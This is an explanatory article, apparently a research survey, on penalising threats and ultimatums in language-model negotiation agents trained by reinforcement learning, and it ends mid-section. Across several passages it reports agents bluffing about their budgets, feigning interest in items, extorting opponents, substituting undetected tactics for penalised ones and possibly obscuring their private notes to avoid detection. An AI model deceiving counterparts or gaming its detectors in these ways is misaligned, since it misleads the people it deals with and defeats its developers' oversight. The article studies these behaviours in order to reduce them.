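# Reward penalties on threats and ultimatums in negotiation agents trained by reinforcement learning

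## How negotiation agents are trained and what a reward penalty does

A negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains on somebody's behalf over things such as a price, the division of goods or the terms of a contract. Most current agents are language models, which are programs that generate text. Developers train them to bargain better with reinforcement learning, a method in which the program tries different actions, receives a numerical score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score is usually the agent's own profit, which doesn't reflect how the agent got the other side to agree, so an agent that threatens a buyer scores the same as one that gets the same price by argument.

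A reward penalty makes the score reflect that difference. The developer chooses a tactic to penalize, such as a threat or an ultimatum, and sets up a detector (a fixed rule, a classifier or a second language model acting as judge) to check every practice negotiation for it. Whenever the detector finds the tactic, the agent loses some of its reward.

### Prices, threats and bluffs in one small sale

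*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of language models that bargain with one another, gives an introductory example in which a buyer and a seller haggle over a kilogram of rice. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for $2, and the seller can sell it there for $1. These market trades are their outside options, which are what each side gets if the talks end without a deal. They also set the reservation prices, which are the most the buyer should pay ($2) and the least the seller should accept ($1). The $1 gap between these prices is the surplus. Any price within the gap leaves both sides better off than walking away, and the price determines how they divide the surplus. They split it evenly at $1.50, while at $1.80 the seller gains 80 cents over its outside option and the buyer gains 20.

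So why would they settle at one price and not another? The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that the range itself gives no answer. At any price strictly inside it, at least one side would have given more ground to save the deal, and the other side knows this. What settles the matter is what each expects the other to accept, and bargaining tactics work on those expectations. Suppose the seller wants $1.80. It has at least four things it could say:

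- "Pay $1.80, or I will get every stallholder here to refuse to serve you." This is a **threat**: it makes harm to the other side conditional on its refusing a demand.
- "$1.80 is my final offer." This is an **ultimatum**: an offer presented as final, with no deal as the only alternative.
- "If you won't go above 90 cents, I'll sell to the market for $1." This is a **warning**: it tells the buyer what the seller would do anyway, in its own interest.
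- "Another customer has just offered me $1.80." If nobody has, this is a **bluff**: a false claim about the facts or about the speaker's own intentions.

The distinction between threats and warnings comes from Schelling, although he used the word "threat" for both. In some threats, he wrote, the speaker only communicates their incentives, as when a shop promises to cut its price if a competitor does. In others, the speaker announces an act they would have no reason to perform. People who want an agent to stop making threats usually mean this second kind. The categories overlap, and both threats and ultimatums can be sincere or bluffs.

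Researchers who label real messages must draw the same distinctions. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) counts a message as a threat when the speaker signals that it will worsen the opponent's position unless the opponent gives way. An aggressive tone is not enough, and a remark that the talks may fail counts only if the speaker uses that prospect as leverage. By this rule, some ultimatums are also threats.

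A threat works only if the other side believes it. Once the buyer has refused, the seller gains nothing by spending its afternoon turning the stallholders against him, and a buyer who sees this can ignore the threat. Ultimatums have the same weakness. A seller that has called $1.80 final and is then offered $1.50 must choose between making 50 cents and making nothing. Schelling's answer is commitment, in which the speaker visibly changes its own incentives so that backing down would leave it worse off than carrying on. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller must then accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible prices, there is no sale and the whole surplus is lost.

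Language models in training rarely have any such device. In the game that Miceli-Barone and colleagues built, an agent can send a message, make an offer or declare that there is no deal, so it can hurt the other side only by refusing to trade. It could not carry out a threat about the stallholders, and making one would help only if the counterpart took it seriously. There is some reason to think that many would. When one agent knew both price limits and the other knew only its own, a judging model rated how readily the less informed agent accepted its opponent's unverifiable claims, on a scale from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting). Five untrained models averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, which falls between the scale's labels "evaluates claims critically" and "tends to trust". Those ratings come from talk about prices, though, and a model might treat a threat differently.

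### How a score changes what the agent says

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first negotiation agents trained end to end on dialogue, and its procedure is still a good outline of how such agents are trained. The model first learns to imitate human negotiations, then practises by talking with a partner until the conversation ends. The environment scores the outcome, and the training program compares that score with the average of earlier ones. The program then makes every word the agent produced somewhat more probable in similar situations if the score was above average, or less probable if it was below. The change is larger for words near the end of the conversation.

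Suppose the score in the rice sale is the seller's share of the surplus, and the average score so far is 0.50. A sale at $1.80 scores 0.80, which is 0.30 above the average. With the discount that Lewis and colleagues chose, 0.95 per step, the last word gets the full 0.30 of credit and a word ten steps earlier gets about 0.18. The procedure doesn't identify which sentence led to the price, so if the seller made a threat along the way, the threat becomes more probable together with the greeting and the remarks about the quality of the rice. Over thousands of conversations, the greeting's credit averages out because it appears in good and bad outcomes alike, but threats keep a positive average credit if they go with better prices.

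Later systems keep this outline but score the outcome differently. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives its buyer a reward of 1 for driving the price down to the seller's cost and 0 for spending the entire budget. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) rewards a seller according to the value of the contract it signs and gives it a fixed penalty if it signs none. Both also penalize things like malformed messages, bids over budget or dragging out the talks, but neither scores tactics.

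How a reward scores failed negotiations changes what an ultimatum means. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* the seller has no outside option, so failing to agree always scores worse than the worst contract it could accept. Judged by its own reward, every "final offer" from that seller is a bluff. Scoring also affects what agents learn. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gave zero both to a sensible refusal and to a deal worse than the agent's reservation price, and reinforcement learning then eroded the selectivity that the model had learned from examples. An agent has no reason to maintain a distinction that doesn't affect its score, such as the one between a threat and an argument.

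The agent also needs a partner to practise with. In self-play, the partner is a copy of the agent or of its starting version. Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed, because when both sides learned at once their language drifted away from human language. They also inserted one round of imitating human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The usual tool today is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started as; *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* sets its weight at 0.04. Staying close to human language lets people understand the agent. It also matters for penalising a tactic, because a detector that reads English would miss threats that two agents made in a private code.

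The choice of partner probably affects the agent's use of threats directly. A frozen partner that gives in to threats will keep giving in, and so keep rewarding them, throughout training, whereas a partner that is also being trained may learn that the threats are empty.

### Subtracting the penalty

In its simplest form the penalised reward is

R = U − λ × D

where U is the agent's payoff, D is the detector's verdict (1 if it found the tactic in the conversation, 0 if it did not) and λ is the size of the penalty. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control*, used a rule of this shape to take 2 points from a simulated fruit seller for certain false claims.

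In the dialogue where the seller threatens the buyer and gets $1.80, the payoff is 0.80. The detector reports a threat, so with λ = 0.3 the reward is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The seller would also have received 0.50 by making its case without a threat and settling at $1.50, so training favours neither approach. A threat that brought in $1.90 would still earn a higher reward, even after the penalty. Because the penalty depends on the detector's verdict, the agent learns to avoid being flagged. If the detector missed the $1.80 threat, the reward would stay at 0.80, and the next update would make both threats in general and that undetected wording more probable.

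The table follows the same seller through several ways of responding to the penalty. The prices are invented.

| What the seller does | Price | Threat detected? | Payoff | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens the buyer | $1.80 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Argues its case without a threat | $1.50 | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Invents a rival customer | $1.80 | No | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Never mentions that it could sell elsewhere | $1.30 | No | 0.30 | 0.30 |
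| Gives way early | $1.20 | No | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The seller with the imaginary customer earns the highest reward, although the developer wants the outcome in the second row, where the threats disappear and little else changes. This seller's behaviour is an example of substitution, a shift from the penalised tactic to an unpenalised one that has a similar effect on the other side. The formula encourages substitution wherever the agent can use such a tactic.

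The seller that doesn't mention the open market illustrates over-suppression, the loss of legitimate statements that resemble the penalised tactic. "I can get $1 elsewhere" is true and useful to both sides, but it resembles "give me more or else", and an overly sensitive detector may penalise both. The risk is especially high when the penalty targets ultimatums. When *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning, the share of messages containing phrases such as "firm", "final offer" and "non-negotiable" rose from 3% to 23% in a task based on Craigslist sales, mostly in courteous wording. In some of these messages, the agent was presumably stating a real limit, which a negotiator has to be able to do.

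In the last row, the agent has become a weaker bargainer. It concedes too soon or loses deals it should have closed, which lowers the deal rate (the share of negotiations that end in agreement). These results can occur together. For example, an agent might replace half of its threats with bluffs and drop its honest warnings. The detector reports no threat in every row but the first, so a falling count of threats cannot show which of these results has occurred.

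### What direct evidence exists

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a training run that specifically penalized a bargaining agent for threats or ultimatums. The closest run involved persuasion instead of bargaining. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the prosecutor in cases from London's Old Bailey court, with another model as the juror. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty, minus 0.3 for each of eleven forbidden tactics that a judging model found. These tactics include threats, which Wei and colleagues class as coercive, as well as false information and impersonating an authority.

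After 200 training steps, the penalty had cut the number of forbidden tactics per game by 56.7% in the smaller of the two main models and by 55.3% in the larger, when neither had first been trained on clean demonstrations. Coercive tactics fell more than distortive ones such as fabricating evidence. The models also gained less persuasive power than they did when the reward depended only on belief.

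The run shows that a penalty can remove recognisable forms of verbal pressure when those forms were earning reward. This is encouraging, but it is not a result about threats. Threats were not among the six forbidden tactics that the models used most, and Wei and colleagues report the reduction for the coercive group as a whole. Much of that group was language like "I urge you to update your belief". A prosecutor in this game has little to threaten a juror with, there is no surplus to divide, and neither side can walk away to a better offer. The scheme did not list ultimatums, and the closest tactic it did list, "Time Pressure", was allowed.

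*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a telephone agent for debt collection in Thailand, where the law forbids collectors to threaten debtors. The agent can speak only sentences from a catalogue that the client has approved, which prevents threats as long as nobody approves one. Because this design restricts the agent's language instead of penalizing threats, it provides no evidence of how an agent with free use of language responds to a penalty. An agent limited to a few dozen sentences also has little room to bargain.

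The best remaining evidence comes from penalties on falsehoods and on broken agreements. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) studies deception in four kinds of dialogue, including a task in which two agents divide a set of items and get nothing if they fail to agree. In these cases, as with penalties on threats, the forbidden act helps the agent gain a payoff, and the agent loses some reward when a detector flags the act. Lies also resemble threats in that both fail if the counterpart does not believe them.

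The analogy is weakest at the detector. Liao and colleagues could check the seller's claim that its apples were the best on the stall against a table of fruit quality. A broken agreement leaves a similar record of what the agent promised and what it did. A threat has no such record to check because it concerns something the speaker has not done yet. Even perfect knowledge of the facts would not settle whether a sentence is a threat, since a sincere threat is still a threat, so the detector has to identify the sentence's purpose.

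Another difference, on the agent's side, may make threats easier to train away than lies. Wei and colleagues found that some fabrications came from models that failed to detect that their own claims were unsupported, and a penalty has trouble correcting an error the model can't detect. Making a threat doesn't involve this kind of error. However, an agent that stops making threats can easily switch to warnings or ultimatums, which often differ from threats by only a few words.

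## Choosing which tactics to penalise and detecting them

The same sentence can be a threat from one speaker and a warning from another, so a developer has to decide exactly what to penalise before building a detector. A transcript in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* shows how much this choice matters. A buyer trained on its share of the surplus haggled over a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer had a budget of $56, the seller had a cost of $23.24, and neither knew the other's figure. The buyer offered $10 and then $25, and the seller asked for $35. "$30? I can go no higher," the buyer answered. "That's my best offer." The seller accepted the $30 offer.

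The buyer could in fact have paid $26 more. Both agents write private notes before they speak, and in the note before this line the buyer wrote that $35 was "still under my budget of $56, so it's viable" and called its $30 offer "a strong pressure point". The seller treated the limit as real in its own note, writing that the buyer "has capped their offer at $30". This looks like a successful bluff, although the line may not be the only reason it worked. The seller had earlier claimed, also falsely, that it couldn't go below $30, so the buyer was offering the lowest price the seller had said it could accept.

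### The same words with two budgets

A buyer whose budget really is $30 could say the same words. The conversation would be identical, but several plausible definitions of the forbidden tactic would classify it differently.

| What the developer penalises | Budget of $56 | Budget of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| An offer presented as final | Yes | Yes |
| A statement that the speaker believes to be false | Yes | No |
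| A false statement that breaks trust the speaker invited | Depends on local custom | No |
| An implied act that the speaker would have no reason to perform | Yes, if the line implies walking away | No |
| Harm that leaves the other side worse off than its outside option | No | No |

The fourth row is a threat in Schelling's stricter sense. If the seller had held out for $35, the buyer with $56 would have gained $21 by accepting and nothing by leaving, so walking out would have been against its interest. The buyer with $30 could not have paid $35, so the same line from that buyer is a warning.

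The last row depends on a baseline, which is how well off each party would be if the two had never met. A buyer who leaves deprives the seller of a profit, $6.76 at a price of $30, but the seller is no worse off than if this buyer had never appeared. The rice seller who threatens to turn every stallholder against a customer would make that customer worse off than if they had never met. Without this baseline, every refusal to trade would count as harm and every bargaining position as a threat.

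Researchers who label threats tend to define them narrowly. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied pairs of language models that share out a common pool of resources. Their codebook for threatening language excludes neutral warnings, firm preferences and plain refusals. The $30 line would probably count as a firm preference under this codebook, even though it is false. Developers would therefore want different detectors for deception and coercion.

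### True and false final offers

A true final offer helps both sides because it saves them from haggling over prices that one of them can't accept. It therefore seems natural to penalise only false final offers, though there is a serious argument that even those are harmless.

*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* defines a lie as asserting something that one believes to be untrue, and an unethical lie as one that also breaks trust the speaker has invited. Custom determines whether the speaker has invited trust. A used-car dealer invites the customer to rely on statements about a car's airbags but, at least in the United States, not on statements about the lowest acceptable price, because both sides expect such claims to be false and discount them. The $30 line is a permissible lie on this account. The paper also describes a dealer who loses a sale by being honest.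 The dealer says three times that the lowest price is $32,000, which is true, but the customer assumes there is room to negotiate, offers $26,000, and eventually leaves, disappointed and slightly insulted.

The argument assumes that listeners discount claims about limits, but the paper itself gives reasons to doubt this for machines. People may trust a chatbot on price when they wouldn't trust a human dealer. Expectations also differ between countries (the paper's example is Scandinavia, where negotiators expect much fuller disclosure), so an agent tuned to American habits could deceive people elsewhere. The assumption also looks false for the listening model in the cologne sale, since the seller took the cap literally in its private note.

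The honest dealer example can also support the opposite conclusion. The customer disbelieves the dealer because false final offers are common. If a penalty made an agent's final offers reliably true, and counterparts knew they were, the agent could say "$32,000 is the lowest I can go" and save the sale. Because this benefit depends on reputation, it wouldn't appear in training against a partner that has no information about the penalty.

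Revealing everything would still cost the agent money. Bargaining over the same cologne, the untrained version of the buyer truthfully offered "$56—my max budget", paid $56 and kept none of the surplus. An agent that may not lie about its limit doesn't have to reveal it, and can say only "I'm offering $30". "I won't go above $30" is harder for a developer to judge, because it describes an intention and there is no private number to compare it with. The statement becomes false only if the buyer later raises its offer, and in the cologne sale the seller accepted before that could happen.

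### Walking away

Whether leaving a negotiation is self-interest or punishment depends on what the agent gives up. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* includes a sample negotiation over a used laptop in which the buyer can pay at most $850 and the seller needs at least $1,100. Each states its limit truthfully and the buyer quits, which costs the buyer nothing because no price would have suited both. In a companion example, the buyer can pay $1,200 and the seller at one point offers $1,150. Walking out on that offer would have cost the buyer $50, and the buyer might have done it to punish the seller, to look tough in later deals, or by mistake.

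The same comparison helps to separate warnings from threats. "Then I'll buy elsewhere" is a warning if the speaker can get a better price elsewhere. If the offer on the table is the best available, the speaker is either bluffing or threatening to hurt both sides. Someone who reads only the transcript can't tell whether a better price was available, but the developer of a simulated market can, having set the prices.

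Penalising an agent whenever it hurts the other side at a loss to itself would also penalise it for rejecting a profitable offer, which is how a bargainer resists a counterpart who wants nearly everything. Two experiments suggest that agents without this option might end up with worse deals.

### The case against a blanket ban

In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained two neural networks to divide three goods by exchanging numbers, with no language. One network made offers and the other accepted or rejected them. The two valued the goods differently, so a sensible division could give each 4 points out of a possible 6. If they reached no deal within 20 rounds, each scored −1.

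At first the accepting network agreed to almost anything. After about 1,600 training games it began letting the talks run out, which drove both scores down to −1, and the offering network then conceded more. Chang calls this a non-credible threat, which in game theory means a threat that a rational agent would have no reason to carry out. In a simpler version, agents could offer only an even split or a 90–10 split of a pie that shrank by a tenth each round. The responder's reward also rose over training in this version while the proposer's fell, and Chang infers that the responder had learned to reject the opening offer.

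In the result with three goods, the accepting network may have ended up with failed deals by accident. Elsewhere in the same work, a network playing a scripted opponent learned that waiting brought better offers, kept waiting longer and overshot the deadline. If the accepting network made the same mistake, the offering network would have had the same reason to concede, but it would be odd to call the mistake a threat. Chang also tested only one set of preferences. The finding does fit earlier simulations by Nowak and colleagues, which Chang recounts. In those simulations, agents that refused low offers and made fair ones took over the population, but only when agents could see one another's record of refusals.

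Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, provide a more careful demonstration in a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Each episode lasted 100 rounds. In half of the episodes an agent faced another learning agent, and in the other half it faced a simple program with randomly chosen habits, without being told which. Agents trained this way ended up cooperating under two different learning algorithms.

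Weis and colleagues then took the process apart:

1. An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to work out what its opponent was doing and adapt within the episode.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which here means playing so that the victim's best response is to cooperate while the extortionist takes the larger share.
3. They set two extortionists against each other and let both learn. Each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both became more cooperative.

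When Weis and colleagues removed the simple programs from training, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents fell into mutual defection. These comparisons give their causal explanation much stronger support than Chang's has.

The results may not carry over to language, because neither experiment used any. In both, the other side changed its behaviour in response to an act, either a rejected offer or a defection, and a detector that only reads messages would not penalise such acts. The experiments are therefore evidence against penalising refusals and walkouts, but they provide little evidence about penalising threatening sentences.

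Chang's accepting network had to lose deals before the offers improved, but a language model could say "I'd rather have no deal than a tenth of the pie" and perhaps get a better offer straight away. If a penalty covers that sentence, the agent can only convey that preference by losing the deal.

The mechanism Weis and colleagues found may also be hard to reproduce in a sale. Extortion works in their game because each round affects the next 99, whereas the cologne buyer could send at most six messages and had no further dealings with the seller. Weis and colleagues suggest that their finding is relevant to language models because these also adapt within a conversation, but the experiment used small networks with two possible moves. I would not treat either result as a forecast for haggling in English. The middle step is still important for developers, because an agent that could adapt but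 not push back was exploited by one that could. A broad penalty on one agent might create the same imbalance if its counterparts have no penalty.

A developer could allow threats that resist extraction and penalise threats that extract. That requires a benchmark, such as an even split. In the rice sale, a buyer who would rather leave than pay more than $1.50 is resisting, and a seller who would rather leave than take less than $1.80 is extracting. A simulation contains both reservation prices, so an even split is easy to calculate, but the choice of benchmark is a moral judgement on which people differ. A simpler rule exempts all refusals to trade and penalises only threats of harm beyond the loss of the deal. This rule works in ordinary markets but works badly where one side has no tolerable outside option, as when the only pharmacy in town refuses to sell a medicine except at a ruinous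 price.

### Criteria for a penalisable tactic

These cases point to four conditions that a tactic should meet before it costs an agent any reward:

- The tactic leaves the other side worse off than its outside option, or works by making the other side believe something false.
- The agent can make any legitimate point without it. Otherwise the penalty produces over-suppression.
- The training environment holds the facts that a detector needs to recognise it.
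- Agents actually use it when nobody penalises them. If they don't, the detector can produce only false alarms.

False claims about a limit meet these conditions well. They mislead, an agent can be firm without them, and the simulation records the real limit. Final offers as a whole do not meet the conditions, because many are true and a negotiator needs some way to say that an offer is final. Threats of harm outside the negotiation clearly meet the first two conditions but not the third, and they may be rare when the worst an agent can do is refuse to trade.

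### What different detectors catch

The choice of tactic limits the choice of detector. The table shows four kinds of detector applied to the cologne buyer's line, to the same line from a buyer with only $30, and to the rice seller's threat about the stallholders.

| Detector | "I can go no higher", budget $56 | Same words, budget $30 | Threat about the stallholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | Flags it if "no higher" is on the list | Flags it too | Flags it only if the list has a matching phrase |
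| Judging model that reads the conversation | May flag an ultimatum, cannot establish the lie | Same verdict | Probably flags it |
| Claimed limit against private limit | Flags it | Passes it | Misses it |
| Offers alone | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Matching word patterns takes little compute and always classifies the same text the same way. But a list made up of "firm", "final offer" and "non-negotiable" would miss the cologne buyer, and training would reward an agent for finding more such gaps. Even a longer list couldn't reliably separate true claims about limits from false ones. In the laptop negotiations, "I can't go below $1,100" is true, but "I can't go that low" is false when a seller with a $900 limit says it in response to a $950 offer.

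A judging model can recognise paraphrases and take context into account, but how well it does so is uncertain, even for tactics that are easier to define than threats. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) studies a board game in which players negotiate privately and then all move at once. Three experts labelled 128 messages for eight negotiation tactics, and the models reached moderate agreement with them. Crowd workers had earlier labelled the same tactics inconsistently, so part of the difficulty probably lies in how the tactics are defined, and an unclear definition limits how consistently a judge can apply it.

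*An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024) gives a higher estimate. Its models matched the human codes for 70% to 73% of the material. New coders then reviewed the disagreements without knowing which code came from the model, and they preferred the model's choice 68% of the time, which raised the estimated accuracy to 91%. That estimate is somewhat generous because it counts a code as correct whenever the model and the first human coder agreed. It is also an average over all codes, so a model can score 91% while doing badly on a rare one. Models used as judges can also disagree with one another.

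A developer could let the judge read the agent's private notes, where the phrase "strong pressure point" reveals the cologne buyer's bluff. But the penalty might then reward the agent for writing less revealing notes.

Comparing a claimed limit with the private one avoids guesswork about tone. When the buyer says it can go "no higher" than $30, the program looks up its budget ($56) and finds that the claim is false. Liao and colleagues checked a fruit seller's claims against a table in a similar way. The check still works after training, because whoever deploys the agent knows its limit. However, it needs a definite claim, and the same buyer's opening statement that it was "really tight on budget" is misleading but contains no number to test. Contracts with many terms are harder to check, because a party might accept a low price in return for a long warranty and so have no single limit.

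### Reading the offers instead of the words

The remaining kind of detector ignores language and tracks conduct. It checks whether the agent repeats the same offer, stops conceding or walks away from a profitable deal. This is hard in free conversation. A seller that mentions $1,150 could be making an offer, citing a market price or thinking aloud, so a program would have to interpret the sentence before it could count offers.

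*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* avoids this problem by giving each agent separate commands for making a binding offer, accepting or rejecting the current offer, sending a message, and ending the talks. Messages do not affect the state of the deal, so every price, rejection and exit in the log is unambiguous. The cologne study similarly has a coded bid beside each spoken line.

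From such a log a program can calculate how much an agent concedes. For a buyer with limit b who moves from an offer of p₁ to an offer of p₂, the concession rate is

(p₂ − p₁) / (b − p₁)

or the share of its remaining room that the buyer gives up. The cologne buyer's move from $10 to $25 gives 15/46, or 33%, and its move from $25 to $30 gives 5/31, or 16%. So the buyer was still conceding when it claimed that it could go no higher, and a check for stubbornness would find nothing wrong. If it had then repeated $30 twice, the rate would have dropped to zero with $26 of room left, which is the pattern that a developer might want to flag. A buyer whose budget really is $30 has no room left, and the formula divides by zero. The program has to treat that buyer as a separate case, or it will penalise an agent for reaching its limit.

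The laptop study also shows that a reward can use the log directly. One term in its reward checks whether an agent accepted an offer worse than one it had earlier refused, and whether it proposed terms worse than ones its opponent had already turned down. That term rewards consistency and doesn't address threats, but a similar check could compare what an agent got by walking out with the last offer it received, and so identify walkouts that left the agent worse off.

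An agent can't escape this kind of check by rephrasing its messages. However, the check covers only conduct, so it misses a threat about the stallholders if the seller keeps lowering its price. It can also penalise an agent for quietly holding firm, which the experiments by Chang and by Weis and colleagues suggest an agent may need to do. The check is most useful when combined with a language detector. If an agent calls $30 final in a message and its next binding offer is $33, the log shows that $30 was not final.

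### False alarms when threats are rare

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a judging model and a check on the substance of proposals detect lies in Diplomacy. The 1,000 test messages contained 80 lies. The judging model, a small version of Llama 3.1, flagged 412 truthful messages as lies. Only 14.7% of its flags were correct, which implies that it caught about 71 lies.

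Their alternative translates a message into the moves it proposes, then uses value estimates from CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy program, to calculate what the recipient would gain if the sender kept its word, what the recipient would lose if the sender didn't, and what the sender would gain from the deception. A classifier combines these figures with the text. It raised one false alarm, and 95% of its flags were correct, which implies that it caught only about 19 of the 80 lies. It missed lies that contained no explicit proposal. The test covered lies, not threats, and a stronger judge would presumably do better, but the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases is likely to be similar for any tactic that appears in few messages.

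Suppose a seller agent sends six messages in each of 1,000 practice negotiations, and 20 of the negotiations include one threat. The detector catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages. It therefore catches 18 of the 20 threats, but it also flags at least one message in 11.4% of the harmless negotiations (1 − 0.98⁶), or about 112 of 980. If every flagged negotiation were penalised, about 86% of the 130 penalties would fall on negotiations that contain no threat.

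False alarms need not ruin the training. With a penalty of 0.3 per flagged negotiation, negotiations with a threat lose about 0.27 on average and harmless ones about 0.03, so the agent still does better without threats. If the false alarms were random, they would mostly add noise.

Detectors raise false alarms mostly on sentences that look like threats. In the invented figures for the rice sale, the seller got $1.50 when it mentioned that it could sell elsewhere and $1.30 when it didn't, so the remark was worth 0.20 of the surplus. At a penalty of 0.3, the agent does better by dropping this honest remark if the detector flags it more than two times in three, and at a penalty of 0.6, if the detector flags it more than one time in three. A detector's average false-alarm rate is a poor measure of this risk. The developer needs the rate for honest warnings and true final offers, and can get it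 by writing a few hundred of them and running the detector.

Because threats are rare, the total number of flags is also a poor measure of progress. Suppose training cuts the number of negotiations with threats from 20 to 2. The detector then flags about 2 real threats and 114 harmless negotiations, so total flags fall by only 11%, from 130 to 116, even though threats have fallen by 90%. A developer who watches the total might decide that the penalty is too weak and raise it, which would mainly punish honest warnings.

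If a second check on the flagged negotiations clears 90% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real threats, the original 130 flags shrink to about 28, of which 17 are real. This assumes that the two detectors make different mistakes, which is more plausible for a judging model paired with a check on private limits or offers than for two judging models. Human readers can also review the flagged negotiations, but they need a random sample of the unflagged ones too, to find threats that the detector missed.

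## What negotiators learn when only the payoff is rewarded

A developer who adds a penalty from the start will have trouble telling what it did. Suppose a model makes threats in 2% of its negotiations before training and still does so after training with a penalty. Training on payoff alone might have raised the rate to 20%, and the penalty prevented that. Or the agent might never have learned to threaten more often, and the penalty only punished messages wrongly flagged as threats. To find out, the developer has to train another copy of the model with the same partner, prices and number of steps, and reward it only for its payoff.

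This baseline run also shows which behaviour earns the extra money. A penalty on threats is of little use if the agent's gains come from other behaviour, as they mostly do in the runs below. The researchers measured prices, deal rates and sometimes honesty, but didn't set out to count threats, so the evidence about threats is indirect.

### Feigned interest and repeated demands

Lewis and colleagues published the earliest of these runs in 2017. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to hold 5,808 negotiations over a handful of books, hats and balls. Each person knew how many points each item was worth to them, with the whole collection worth 10, but not what the items were worth to the other person. If the two failed to agree, both scored 0.

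A model that imitated these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Lewis and colleagues improved it by training a copy with reinforcement learning against the imitating model and by adding a planning step. In this step, the agent drafts ten possible messages, simulates five endings to the conversation for each, and sends the message with the best average score.

The improved agents sometimes feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to them. In one conversation, an agent with both improvements could earn points only from the two hats, worth 5 each. It began by asking for everything except the ball. When its human partner refused, it gave up the books and took the hats for a perfect score of 10. The partner got 6. The people whose conversations the model had imitated were generally honest, and nobody had programmed the trick. Checking whether the agent's statements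 were true wouldn't catch it, because the agent only asked for the books and then stopped asking.

Against the imitating model, reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people, the results were less flattering:

| Agent | Average score, failed talks counting as 0 | Average score in completed deals | Deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 6.2 | 77% |
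| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 6.4 | 67% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 7.1 | 72% |
| Both | 4.6 | 8.0 | 57% |

The agents with both improvements got excellent terms when they reached a deal, but they tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the imitating model, but people often preferred to leave with nothing. A demand that never changes puts the other side in much the same position as an ultimatum, even if the agent never calls it final. The agents also often opened messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents learned this because messages that opened with agreement rarely met further argument in the human conversations.

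Testing only against the training partner would have made stonewalling look purely beneficial. A baseline run therefore needs tests against counterparts the agent didn't train with, ideally including people.

### Misleading messages before any training

Miceli-Barone and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, measured honesty alongside price. In each round of their game, the buyer and the seller simultaneously submit a message and a price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If they still haven't traded after the last round, both score zero. The researchers varied what each side knew:

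- **Full information:** both sides know both reservation prices.
- **Buyer unaware:** the seller knows both, while the buyer knows its own and a range that contains the seller's.
- **Seller unaware:** the buyer knows both, while the seller knows its own and a range that contains the buyer's.
- **Both unaware:** each side knows its own reservation price and a range for the other's.

A judging model, GPT-5.2, was then given each conversation and both reservation prices, and rated how honest an agent had been about its own. It gave a 0 for an outright lie, 1 for a misleading claim that was technically true, 2 for only withholding information, 3 for being open about its limit while pursuing its own interest, and 4 for helping the other side at its own expense.

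Five untrained models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 when they knew more than the other side, so they were already misleading their counterparts before anyone had rewarded them for a good price. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose true limit for a loaf of bread was $1.32 told the buyer "I can't go below $2.30" and sold it at that price.

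Knowing more and misleading the other side did not lead to better prices, however. With all five models, the side that knew less got more than half of the surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 52% as a buyer with full information and 70% as a buyer that didn't know the seller's limit. This may be because agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened with a price beyond it in about two thirds of negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% under full information. They then conceded a lot but still finished ahead. Their better-informed opponents made softer opening offers and conceded more than under full information. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this to Schelling's point about commitment, because a bargainer who doesn't know how little there is to gain may hold out for more.

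### What payoff training added

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to maximise its share of the surplus, with a score of zero for no deal. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ mainly in how they limit the effect of any one word on an update. Some runs trained only the buyer and others only the seller, each against a frozen, untrained opponent. Afterwards the trained and untrained versions played the same scenarios, so differences in the goods or price limits couldn't distort the comparison.

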